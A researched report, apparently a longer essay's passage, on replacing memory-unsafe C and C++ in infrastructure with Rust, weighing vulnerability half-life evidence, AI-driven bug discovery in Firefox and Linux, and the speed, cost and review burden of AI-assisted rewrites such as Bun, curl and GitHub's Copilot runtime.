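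Server operators usually prefer Ubuntu's long-term support releases, which come out every two years. The latest, 26.04, still uses the C versions of cp, mv and rm because Canonical held back the Rust versions over eight open bugs. (An audit of the Rust utilities found many flaws, but none involved memory safety.) Organizations that install only long-term releases will have to wait until 2028 for the complete set of Rust utilities, if Ubuntu keeps to its usual cycle.

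The security gain is probably modest too, because these utilities mostly work on files for users who are already logged in. Infrastructure operators worry most about flaws in programs that read data from strangers.

### Chromium, Windows and the choice of what to replace

Chromium's developers started with that kind of program. Vander Stoep reports that they replaced the parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. A parser interprets incoming data, and a browser runs one on whatever a website sends. Chromium's "Rule of 2" allows such code to combine at most two of untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. A parser written in Rust meets the rule without running in a separate locked-down process.

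Three parsers are a tiny part of Chromium, which has 17.7 million lines of memory-unsafe code by CISA's count. Their share of the code understates their importance, because they sit on a route that attackers use. Attackers still have many other routes through Chromium's remaining parsers and its far larger rendering engine.

Microsoft has been rewriting small parts of Windows in Rust since 2023, according to Botmonster Tech. Someone who analyzed a Windows 11 installation found Rust in only six components, one of them from another company. The main example, which handles screen regions in the graphics system, has 177 named Rust functions, and Microsoft can switch it on or off with a setting.

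Galen Hunt, a Microsoft engineer, wrote in December 2025 that he wanted to eliminate every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030. Within days he added that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust and that his work was a research project. Microsoft's head of communications also said there was no plan to rewrite Windows 11 with AI.

In a smaller project, Microsoft engineers converted DirectWriteCore, a library that draws text, from 154,000 lines of C++ to Rust in about six months. This is one of the few real replacements whose pace has been measured. It is equivalent to about 300,000 lines a year, ten times the rate at which the Linux kernel has gained Rust. Evidently, a company can convert a well-defined component quickly when it chooses to. The low totals for Windows and Linux reflect how rarely anyone makes that choice at least as much as how long the work takes.

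Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has gone further with one product, building a new proxy in Rust to replace one based on NGINX, a web server written in C. The replacement is still in progress. This is close to what the governments had in mind, because the proxy is a network-facing program on working infrastructure and its successor is already running. Two other large rewrites on Botmonster Tech's list call for more caution. GitHub moved more than 800,000 lines to Rust, but from TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so the move removed no memory-unsafe code. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, moved from Zig, a less common memory-unsafe language, with AI agents doing the work in 11 days.

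### Infrastructure suppliers and the missing roadmaps

Nearly all of this evidence comes from technology companies and open-source projects. The best available evidence on makers of controllers and medical devices is still Rommel and Mandell's survey of embedded projects.

Its figures allow a rough estimate for devices in service. Suppose the share of new devices with some Rust was close to zero in 2023, is 6.8% in 2026 (the share of current projects using Rust), and rises steadily to 14% in 2029 (the share of respondents who expected to be using Rust by then). If makers ship the same number of devices each year and every device lasts seven years, about 7% of the devices in service in 2029 would contain any Rust. Most of the code in those devices could still be C, and some of the other 93% may use Java, Ada or another memory-safe language. The estimate may also be too high because a current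 project can take years to become a product.

CISA and the FBI asked software makers to publish a memory-safety roadmap for existing products by January 2026. The request had no legal force, and it is unclear how many infrastructure suppliers met it or what they promised. Without that information, the deadline isn't evidence that migration has sped up or that suppliers ignored the request.

A published roadmap would not guarantee that old code disappears, either. CISA's 2023 guidance asked makers to set a date after which they would write new code only in memory-safe languages. A supplier could meet that date and still leave two million lines of C in every controller it sells. Google, the kernel's developers and systemd's developers have all publicly chosen some version of this approach. A more useful number for a utility comparing suppliers would be the amount of C and C++ left in the parts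 of a product that read data from outside, reported every year for the versions in service.

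## Does old code need rewriting, or does it grow safer with age?

Leaving old C and C++ in place saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the old code has few flaws left. Google argued in September 2024 that old code has fewer flaws because people find and fix them over the years. If that is right, most of the billion lines of open-source C and C++ never need rewriting. AI search can now test this argument, because it can go through old code far more thoroughly than people did.

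### Google's half-life argument

Suppose that, in any given year, people are equally likely to find each remaining flaw, however old it is. The number of flaws left in a batch of code then falls by the same proportion every year. Vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code (MLOC), follows a simple formula:

density at age t = density when new × 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the time people take to find and fix half of the flaws. With a half-life of two years, code that starts with 100 flaws per million lines has 50 after two years, 25 after four and about 3 after ten.

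Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, in line with Android and similar projects. The average lifetime is 1.44 times the half-life, so the half-life is 1.7 years. At that rate, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

Google also gives a more cautious ratio of 3.4, based on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022). The study estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 CVEs in 11 large C and C++ projects by checking when developers had last changed the lines around each fix. The estimate for a single flaw can easily be off by two or three years, but the errors largely cancel out in an average. The average lifetime was 4.1 years, ranging from 2.1 years in Chromium to 7.1 in OpenSSL and 8.7 in Tcpdump, a network analysis tool.

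If flaws disappear at these rates, most of them must be in recent code. In a C++ program that doubles in size every six years, as in Google's simulation, and whose flaws have a half-life of 1.7 years, code less than two years old makes up 21% of the lines and contains 64% of the flaws. The older half, written more than six years ago, contains less than 5% of the flaws, so rewriting it would be a huge job with almost no benefit. If the developers instead write all new code in Rust and keep fixing bugs as usual, a third of the flaws are gone after one year and 86% after five.

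The result depends heavily on the lifetime, as the share of flaws left in the old code shows:

| Years since anyone added C or C++ | Average lifetime 2.5 years (Google's simulation) | 4.1 years (all 11 projects) | 7.1 years (OpenSSL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 78% | 87% |
| 5 | 14% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 25% |

Because a real project can't switch to memory-safe languages overnight, Google's simulation spreads the change over ten years. The program has more C++ at the end than at the start, but the number of memory-safety flaws still drops sharply because so much of the remaining C++ is old.

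Android's record fits this well. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities to under 20% while most of its code was still memory-unsafe. Google had counted 27 such flaws in 2024 by September and expected 36 for the year. The decline was even faster than in the simulation, possibly because Google was also making its existing C++ safer. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody found, so they would also fall if old code still had many flaws that were too hard to find.

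### Earlier attempts to measure depletion

Long before AI could search for flaws, researchers were asking whether the supply runs out. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea* examined this using public records up to May 2003. If fixing flaws depletes the supply, people should find fewer in a given release as it ages. Rescorla found no reliable decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Pooling the data in a way that exaggerated any decline gave the supply of flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years, but he could not rule out that there was no depletion.

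Ozment and Schechter had better data in *Milk or Wine*. They worked out by hand when each of 140 flaws had entered OpenBSD, and 87 were already there when the study period began in May 1998. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year period to 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the flaws in the original code, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered.

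This supports depletion, but not Google's formula, because a constant half-life did not fit the OpenBSD data. A curve whose decline slows over time did fit, and it leaves more flaws in very old code than the formula predicts. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time*. Both became less vulnerable with time, although their developers were not necessarily writing more secure code.

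Rediscovery offers another way to judge how many flaws are left. Two people searching a program separately will often find the same flaw if it has only a few, but rarely if it has thousands. In 2017 the US research institute RAND studied a collection of zero-days, some of them still secret. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides on the study, puts their average life expectancy after discovery at 6.9 years and the chance that somebody else would find a given one at 5.7% a year. At that rate, others would take about 12 years to find half of the collection. A quarter of the flaws lasted more than 9.5 years, according to RAND's summary in Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*.

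Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection RAND studied was small and possibly unusual, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often rival spies found them in secret. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used different data and found more overlap between finders, at 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Even so, most flaws had only one known finder, which suggests that there were many flaws to find.

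### A half-life depends on how hard people look

Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone finds it, so the average lifetime excludes undiscovered flaws. Suppose developers wrote 100 flaws into a program in 2006. Fifty were easy to find, with a half-life of three years, and the other 50 were too expensive for anyone to find. By 2026, the records would contain about 50 flaws with a half-life of three years. Anyone who applied that half-life to all 100 would expect about one to remain, but about 50 would still be there.

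The amount of effort also changes from year to year. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes become rarer as fewer flaws remain in a project. For Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. More people may produce more fixes, but a burst of reports also brings in more people to fix them. Rescorla acknowledged having no measure of effort either, as did Ozment and Schechter.

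Rapid growth also makes lifetimes look shorter, because a flaw can't be older than the code it is in. In a program that doubles every six years, half the code is too young to contain a six-year-old flaw. If Google's 2.5 years is the average age of the flaws found in such a program, correcting for growth raises the underlying lifetime to about 3.5 years. New code would then be about 4 times as flawed as five-year-old code, rather than 7.4 times.

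Alexopoulos and colleagues found evidence that code matures, since vulnerable lines were younger on average than other lines. They doubted that this was only because nobody searches the older parts, since they thought people were unlikely to treat old code and even older code very differently. Less encouragingly, the average age of the flaws that people fixed rose by 43 days a year. The distribution of ages did not change shape as it should have if developers were catching up and had mostly old flaws left to fix.

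Fuzzing gave an early indication that better tools keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected modern fuzzers to turn up a burst of old Linux flaws around 2016, after which the average age of flaws would drop, but they saw neither. In the kernel's USB code, one researcher reported batches of flaws in 2017 and 2019, and a different tool then found more in versions that people had already fuzzed extensively.

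AI search has now done the same on a larger scale. In 2026 it found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured suggest that about one FFmpeg flaw in 200 should survive for 16 years, and about one flaw in 700 across all projects for 27. These estimates are rough, because the fitted curve matches the data poorly beyond about 14 years. The OpenBSD flaw came in with a networking feature added in 1998, so it was in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterward.

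A few very old flaws don't refute the half-life argument, since a large program should have some, and Anthropic naturally publicized the most striking ones. Carlini and colleagues say that many of the flaws they found were ten or twenty years old, but an age breakdown of all the findings would be much better evidence. The FFmpeg case partly supports Google, because changing old code made it less safe. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganized the code.

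A more basic limitation for infrastructure is that the formula describes the original project's source code, where a fix removes the flaw for good. A substation controller that never receives updates keeps all its flaws and becomes less safe with age as more of them become public.

### A backlog or a reserve?

AI may be finding so many flaws in old code because it is clearing a finite backlog, in which case the surge will end and the code will be much safer. Or old code may contain many more hidden flaws, and each stronger model will uncover more of them. Rewriting old code is worth far more in the second case, because it removes flaws that no current tool can find.

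Mozilla takes the hopeful view. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla's Bobby Holley argued that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can afford months of costly human work to find one. Closing that gap would favor defenders.

Firefox has the best series of repeated scans. Mozilla said a scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). Mozilla's own team then found dozens more vulnerabilities (Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1*, 2026). Mythos Preview later found 271, 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in total in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025 (Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox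 Bugs in One Month*, 2026).

Mozilla used a stronger model in later scans, so the rising number of vulnerabilities found shows only that the weaker model had missed some, not how many remain. To measure whether fewer remain after each scan, Mozilla would have to repeat a scan with the same model and budget and see whether it found fewer.

The half-life argument can be tested against the Firefox numbers. If people find F flaws a year and each flaw lasts an average of L years, the code must contain about F × L flaws. Before the AI scans, Mozilla was fixing 258 flaws a year, and Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated that flaws in Firefox last 3.7 years on average, which implies a supply of about 950. The 423 fixes in April are less than half of that, so even this record month is consistent with a finite backlog of that size. If AI scans eventually find several thousand old flaws in Firefox, the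 half-life estimate was wrong. In June, Mozilla (2026) was still listing newly reported memory-safety flaws from outside researchers in Firefox 152, but a list of fixes does not show whether those flaws were old or recent.

The Linux kernel looks less reassuring. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security list, wrote in a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, but received five to ten a day from January to March 2026, most of them correct. Kernel flaws last 4.7 years on average before they are fixed, so the old rate implies a supply of 500 to 700 undiscovered flaws. Three months at the new rate would bring in 450 to 900 reports, which may have exhausted the predicted supply by spring. However, the old rate understates the supply, because developers fix many kernel flaws without going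 through the security list.

Tarreau also reported that different people were now finding the same bugs, with duplicate reports arriving daily, which had never happened before. This overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws are left. If two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 that such teams can find, or about 10,000 if only one is the same. One duplicate a day among five to ten reports, sustained for three months, would suggest very roughly 1,000 to 4,000 flaws. That is several times what the old reporting rate implied, but far from endless. Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped that this was clearing a long backlog.

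Other data suggest that a given model runs out of new flaws to find. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger duplicated another of the company's findings, and curl's maintainers had accepted only six of Anthropic's reports, all of low severity.

But these estimates cover only the flaws that current tools can find. Two people using similar models will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which makes the supply look smaller than it is. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 when Carlini and colleagues ran it on the same test programs. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible, since each generation of models can find a finite number of flaws and the next can find more. The evidence so far favors this mixed picture over a nearly exhausted supply, at least outside a few heavily inspected projects such as curl.

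### What Google's density figures measure

A direct count of the flaws left per million lines of code would settle the question. The most quoted densities come from Vander Stoep, who reports about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++ and 0.2 per million lines of its Rust. Neither figure measures how many flaws are in the code today.

The figure of 1,000 flaws per million lines comes from "historical data", so it includes flaws that Google fixed long ago. Applying it to the billion lines of open-source C and C++ would give a million flaws, many of which no longer exist. Google's half-life argument implies a far lower density for Android. If 36 flaws are found a year and flaws last 2.5 years on average, about 90 would be left. If Android has 20 to 45 million lines of C and C++, that is 2 to 4.5 flaws per million lines, several hundred times lower than the historical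 density.

Rust's density of 0.2 flaws per million lines comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator, which places guard areas around large blocks of memory, would have kept attackers from exploiting it. With only one case, the true density could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 1.1. Rust code is also younger, so its flaws have had less time to surface. Still, even 1.1 is about 900 times lower than the 1,000 for C and C++, so Rust's advantage doesn't depend on the exact figure.

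Densities from other projects vary just as widely, mostly because they count different things:

| Code | Flaws per MLOC | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, 1998 to 2005 | 6.6 | Publicly reported flaws of all kinds |
| Firefox, April 2026 | 38 | Flaws of all kinds fixed in one month, per million lines of C and C++ |
| Android, C and C++ | 1,000 | Memory-safety flaws in Google's historical data |
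| Android, C and C++ | 2 to 4.5 | Memory-safety flaws left, if the half-life argument holds |
| Android, Rust | 0.2 | One memory-safety flaw, fixed before release |

In one month, Mozilla fixed more flaws per line of code than people had reported in OpenBSD in 7.5 years. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related OpenBSD flaws as one, which explains part of the gap, but Mozilla's more intensive search probably explains more.

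The historical density of 1,000 flaws per million lines is more useful as a rough estimate of how many flaws new C and C++ code adds. The kernel gains about 1.7 million lines of memory-unsafe code a year, which at that density would add 1,700 memory-safety flaws. Five to ten reports a day come to between 1,800 and 3,700 a year, but these include duplicates and other kinds of flaw, so the backlog would be shrinking slowly at best. If new kernel code has a tenth of the flaw density that Android's C and C++ had, it adds only 170 a year, and the backlog could shrink quickly. Google's advice to stop adding memory-unsafe code therefore makes sense whether or not its half-life estimate is correct. Its advice to leave old code alone is much less certain, especially for code that reads data from outsiders and that few people have searched.

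## How much faster can AI make the rewriting?

Converting C to Rust by hand costs so much that few owners of old code have tried it. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. In the AI-assisted rewrites with known costs, using the models cost between 2 and 31 cents a line. That excludes the cost of having people check the results, and most of these projects had unusually good tests.

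### What C leaves out

A C function that receives a pointer to the weather station's temperature list gets only an address. The code doesn't specify the list's length, which part of the program must free the memory, or whether another part still needs it. The programmer relied on their own understanding of these details, which may have been wrong. Rust's compiler needs this information in the code, so a translator has to work it out from how the rest of the program uses the list.

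Sometimes C code doesn't even state what kind of data an address points to. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe a translation tool they built at Intel. In one example, a C structure contains a bare address, and only a function elsewhere in the program shows that the address points to a lookup table. When the tool included that function in its request to the language model, the model chose the right type ten times out of ten.

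A tool called c2rust avoids the problem by copying C's bare addresses into Rust and marking the code unsafe. Wallach, who manages DARPA's research on C-to-Rust translation, shows its output for a three-line C program that greets the user by name. The Rust version is more than 30 lines long and still crashes if the user gives no name. A handwritten version takes a few lines and handles the missing name. Wang and David, of the University of Bristol, note that translations from C often repeat the original's unsafe use of pointers. Such code compiles as Rust, but attackers can exploit it much as they could the C.

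A good translation can't always behave exactly like the original, either. In another of Wallach's examples, a C program reserves eight characters for a password, and a longer input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right. Google's Gemini model translated the program into Rust without this vulnerability. A translation that matched the C program on every input would have kept it.

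### How the current method works

Most recent projects use some version of this procedure:

1. Ordinary software splits the C program into pieces and sorts them, so that each piece comes after the ones it depends on.
2. A language model drafts the Rust for a piece.
3. The Rust compiler checks the draft, and the model corrects whatever the compiler rejects.
4. The old and new versions run the same tests. In differential fuzzing, they also receive the same random inputs, and any difference in their output points to a possible mistake.
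5. People review the result and decide whether to use it.

*CRISP & CLEAR*, from Galois, a company in DARPA's program, explains why neither older tools nor AI is enough alone. Tools such as c2rust produce unsafe, verbose code, while a language model working without them makes things up and writes code that fails to compile.

Intel's tool starts every Rust file with a line that forbids unsafe code, so the compiler rejects any draft that contains it. The tool then adds a small wrapper that lets the rest of the C program call the translated piece, and runs the project's tests on the combined program. If a test fails, the model translates the piece again from scratch. The wrappers contain unsafe code, but they can be removed once the whole program is in Rust.

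Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* and InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describe how Google used AI and differential fuzzing to replace giflib, a C library for GIF images, with a Rust version. The new version stayed compatible and ran as fast as the old one, but the work still needed human oversight. Image libraries suit this method because a test can check whether two versions produce the same picture. They are also useful to replace because they parse files, and Wallach argues that hand-written parsers cause perhaps 80% of the CVEs in C and C++ programs.

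A translation can pass these checks and still be wrong. Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's designers, argues in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* that Rust's rules keep AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on track. But he often sees an agent's work pass the first few tests and then fail the next one badly because the agent had misunderstood the intended logic.

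### Five rewrites compared

Microsoft's conversion of DirectWriteCore is a rough baseline for rewriting by hand, since Botmonster Tech mentions no use of AI in it. The other four rewrites in the table relied on AI. The last column shows how many lines each project would convert in a year at the same pace, though nobody has kept up any of these paces that long.

| Program | Old language | Lines | Time | Cost of AI models | Lines a year at that pace |
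|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectWriteCore | C++ | 154,000 | 6 months | – | 0.3 million |
| Part of the Ladybird browser | C++ | 25,000 (of Rust) | 2 weeks | – | 0.65 million |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | TypeScript | 800,000 (of Rust) | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | 2.9 million |
| A copy of curl | C | 185,000 | Just over 3 weeks | $8,600 | 3 million |
| Bun | Zig | 535,000 | 11 days | $165,000 | 18 million |

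The four AI-assisted projects were between two and 60 times as fast as the DirectWriteCore rewrite, and two of them were about ten times as fast. Tenfold is a reasonable estimate for a well-tested program whose owner wants the rewrite, but only a rough one, because the teams differed in size and in how carefully they checked the results.

Ladybird's developer worked the most cautiously. According to Willison (2026), the developer chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The developer estimated that the job would have taken several months by hand.

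### Bun in 11 days

The fullest account of an AI-assisted rewrite is for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first spent three hours working out a 600-line guide to turning Zig into Rust with the model (Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*). After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, 64 agents drafted the rest in about two days. Nothing compiled at first. Once Sumner had untangled the dependencies between parts of the program, there were about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in roughly 12 hours. Getting the tests to run and pass took another four or five days.

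Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the rewrite by hand. By that estimate, the AI rewrite was 33 times as fast in calendar time and about 100 times as fast per person. It also beat the target of one million lines per engineer per month that Galen Hunt set for his research at Microsoft.

Bun (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns the project and that Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so Anthropic and Sumner both had an interest in a good result. Still, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner wrote that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) credits much of the success to Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one.

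The Rust version of Bun contains around 13,000 unsafe blocks, according to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*, or one for every 41 lines of the original. Bun needs some of them because it relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++. Many others probably remain because the agents followed the Zig code closely, as their guide required, which made it easier to keep the program's behavior the same. The 11-day translation produced a working Rust program, but a good part of its memory safety is still unproven. Bitfield Consulting expects that checking and cleaning up the unsafe blocks could take much longer than the translation did.

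### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub used Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to rewrite the software that runs Copilot from TypeScript to Rust. The new Rust code is 800,000 lines long, although InfoQ gave that number for the TypeScript in *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026) wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". GitHub replaced the old code piece by piece while it kept releasing new versions.

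GitHub advertised the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. The $120,000 does not cover their time. The team added the 800,000 lines of code in 128 batches, averaging more than 6,000 lines each, and no human read all of it.

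### Do these results carry over to C?

Bun's result is a better guide to rewriting C than GitHub's. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, as C programmers do, and the bugs fixed in one release of the old Bun included several use-after-frees and a write past the end of a block of memory. However, Zig's lists usually store their own length, so a translator has less to guess than with C.

TypeScript uses a garbage collector, so a translator still has to decide which part of the program owns each piece of data, but there are no raw addresses to decode and no hidden memory errors to preserve by accident. GitHub's port is good evidence that a company can manage a very large AI rewrite without halting other work, but we can learn little from it about how hard C is to translate.

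The closest match is the copy of curl that an outside programmer made with AI agents in the autumn of 2026. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), counted 340,000 lines of Rust in place of 185,000 lines of C. He pointed out that AI models had trained on curl's code for years, and that the agents had excellent documentation and thousands of test cases to work from. A controller's private firmware would have none of these advantages unless its owner supplied them. Still, the curl rewrite cost about 5 cents a line, compared with 31 cents for Bun's, so drafting from C does not seem especially expensive.

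### Success rates by program size

DARPA's C-to-Rust translation program, TRACTOR, offers a more systematic test. It aims to produce Rust as good as a skilled developer would write (DARPA, *TRACTOR*). Six teams started work in June 2025, and when Wallach reported on their progress in early 2026, he thought it was too early to say who was winning. MIT Lincoln Laboratory writes the test programs. The first set has 150, according to *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on a competing translation tool. By September 2026 the laboratory had released a second set and three milestone projects, according to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026).

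The second set contains 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen to cover the parts of C that are hardest to make safe. Arvinte and Cornelius ran their tool on it with two models and counted a project as a success only if it passed every test.

| Model | Without test results during translation | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 (94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 (88%) |

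Neither was the strongest model available by August, when Arvinte and Cornelius published these results, so newer ones would probably do better.

Then they tried a much larger program, a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library for working with Git. It has about 112,000 lines of C, and they withheld its tests. The translation cost about $2,500, compiled, and contained no unsafe code. Its help command worked, but other commands crashed immediately. One cause was that the code compared two addresses instead of the data stored there. The model had also left several functions as empty placeholders, which the compiler accepts. After another $6.50 of model use and eight hours of human work, the official benchmark script ran and one command matched the original exactly.

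Bun's rewrite preserved behavior but left many unsafe blocks, while the libgit2 translation had no unsafe blocks but behaved wrongly. Most translations that got both right were of smaller programs. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports six translations that had no unsafe blocks and passed all the tests supplied with the originals. Each took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. The translation of the interpreter for awk, a text-processing language, started from 6,332 lines of C and needed a person to intervene only one to three times.

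For projects between these sizes, much of the evidence is about whether the code compiles. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) compared several methods on whole projects of 11,000 to 83,000 lines. Two older AI methods failed to produce a complete program that compiled. The paper's own method, Claude Code and c2rust succeeded every time, but c2rust's code was heavily unsafe. In a separate test on 100 C projects, *ReCodeAgent* (2026) produced code that compiled for 89, compared with 41 for an earlier agent.

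| Lines of C | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 3,000 | TRACTOR's second set | Up to 94% passed every test |
| 6,332 | awk | Passed all 279 tests, no unsafe blocks |
| 11,000 to 83,000 | Whole projects | All compiled with the best methods |
| 112,000 | libgit2 program | Compiled, but crashed until people helped repair it |

The libgit2 translation was the only one in the table made without tests, so size may not fully explain its poor result. With tests as good as Bun's, it might have gone far better.

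### What Canonical is still trying to solve

Canonical is paying for part of a three-year doctoral project at the University of Bristol to translate programs of several hundred thousand lines from C to Rust. Canonical's announcement, *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026), lists the open questions. How should software divide a large program without losing the context each piece needs? What counts as a correct translation when C doesn't define what the original should do? If the two versions differ, is the translation wrong, or was the original ambiguous?

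The test cases are AppArmor, which limits what programs may do, and snap-confine, which isolates applications from the rest of the system. Canonical has not promised to use the translations. Work starts in late 2026, so the results may not arrive until 2029. This is only one doctoral project, and companies may well answer some of its questions sooner, but Canonical evidently doesn't expect current tools to handle this kind of software reliably.

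Gaps in processor support slow the adoption of Rust in firmware, as they do in the Linux kernel. Another obstacle, Arvinte and Cornelius note, is that fully safe Rust is impossible where a program uses assembly language or controls hardware directly.

### Tests are scarce where they matter most

Wallach warns that old programs often lack good tests and that showing that two programs are equivalent is harder than translating one. If a program has no separate description, the old code, including its mistakes, is the only record of what the program should do.

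AI can write some of the missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries, at an average cost of $13 per library. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches (the points where a program can go one way or another), and they worked as well as expert-written tests for guiding translation. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and the method has not yet been shown to work on programs with a million.

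Tests that AI translates along with the program can also pass when the translation is wrong. *ReCodeAgent* found that in one project the tool's own translated tests showed no failures, while tests that the researchers had checked against the developers' originals showed 57. An owner should therefore keep at least some tests that the translating model neither wrote nor changed.

### How many lines can people review?

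Suppose a skilled reviewer can check 200 lines an hour for 800 hours a year, or 160,000 lines of Rust a year. At that rate, reading all of GitHub's new code would have taken one reviewer five years, or 18 reviewers the whole 14.5 weeks, which helps explain why nobody did it.

AI translations are often longer than the C they replace, which slows review further. The libgit2 translation was 4% longer, awk's was 50% longer and curl's was 84% longer. This contradicts the suggestion in the discussion of kernel code that Rust versions are often half as long. At those ratios, one reviewer could approve roughly 90,000 to 150,000 lines of original C a year, and 100 reviewers could approve 9 million to 15 million. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, checking costs $1.25 per line of Rust, at least four times as much as the AI drafting in any of these cases. The total would still be far below Wallach's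 estimate of $1,000 a line.

Reviewers could go faster by reading only unsafe blocks, code that handles outside data and the connections between components. If those parts make up a tenth of the code, 100 reviewers could approve 90 million to 150 million lines of C a year. Tests and other AI models would have to check the rest. Bun relied heavily on AI review, with two separate reviews of each change.

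How much code review an owner can safely skip depends on what the program does. Fixing a mistake in a developer's JavaScript tool can usually wait for the next update, but a protective relay that trips at the wrong moment can cut off a town's power. The audit of Ubuntu's Rust utilities found 113 problems, according to Botmonster Tech, even though they already had a mature test suite.

### Maintainers can say no

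Stenberg has no plans to adopt either of the two Rust versions of curl that he knows of. He writes that he doesn't believe in rewriting software in any language. During the roughly three weeks agents spent on the second version, curl's developers merged more than 200 bug fixes, none of which were in the Rust copy. He also calculates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl so far in 2026.

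A translated copy could keep up with the original if someone paid for the work. Curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg himself says that each one could be translated for the copies as it appears. GitHub avoided the problem by replacing its runtime gradually while the same team kept developing it. But GitHub owned the code and wanted the change. An outside group that translates an open-source library, as IFP proposes to do on a large scale, must either persuade the maintainers to adopt the translation or keep a rival version up to date for years.

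AI has had a more immediate effect on new code, which doesn't require replacing a working program. Matsakis quotes David Tolnay's figure that Meta's engineers have written twice as much Rust in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. The figure shows how quickly a company can adopt Rust once agents do much of the writing, but it doesn't measure how much C++ Meta has removed.

### Users have to switch too

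Users choose curl partly because programs built for older versions keep working with newer ones. Stenberg argues that a new project would need decades to prove it could do the same. According to Arvinte and Cornelius, a safe translation usually changes how other programs must call the library. A wrapper can keep the old calls working, but it often needs unsafe code. Without a wrapper, the developers of every program that uses the library have to change their code.

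Bun was easier to switch because Anthropic owned both the program and one of its main users, Claude Code, and could switch to the rewrite with an ordinary update. Canonical could also switch Ubuntu's utilities for its users, but it delayed three of them over bugs that could let an attacker swap a file after the program checked it and before the program took its next action.

Makers of regulated equipment may also need certified tools before they can ship a translation. Wallach reports that several companies sell versions of Rust qualified under the main safety standard for cars. Versions for aircraft, trains and spacecraft were still on the suppliers' roadmaps in early 2026.

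## How much of the exposure would a finished migration remove?

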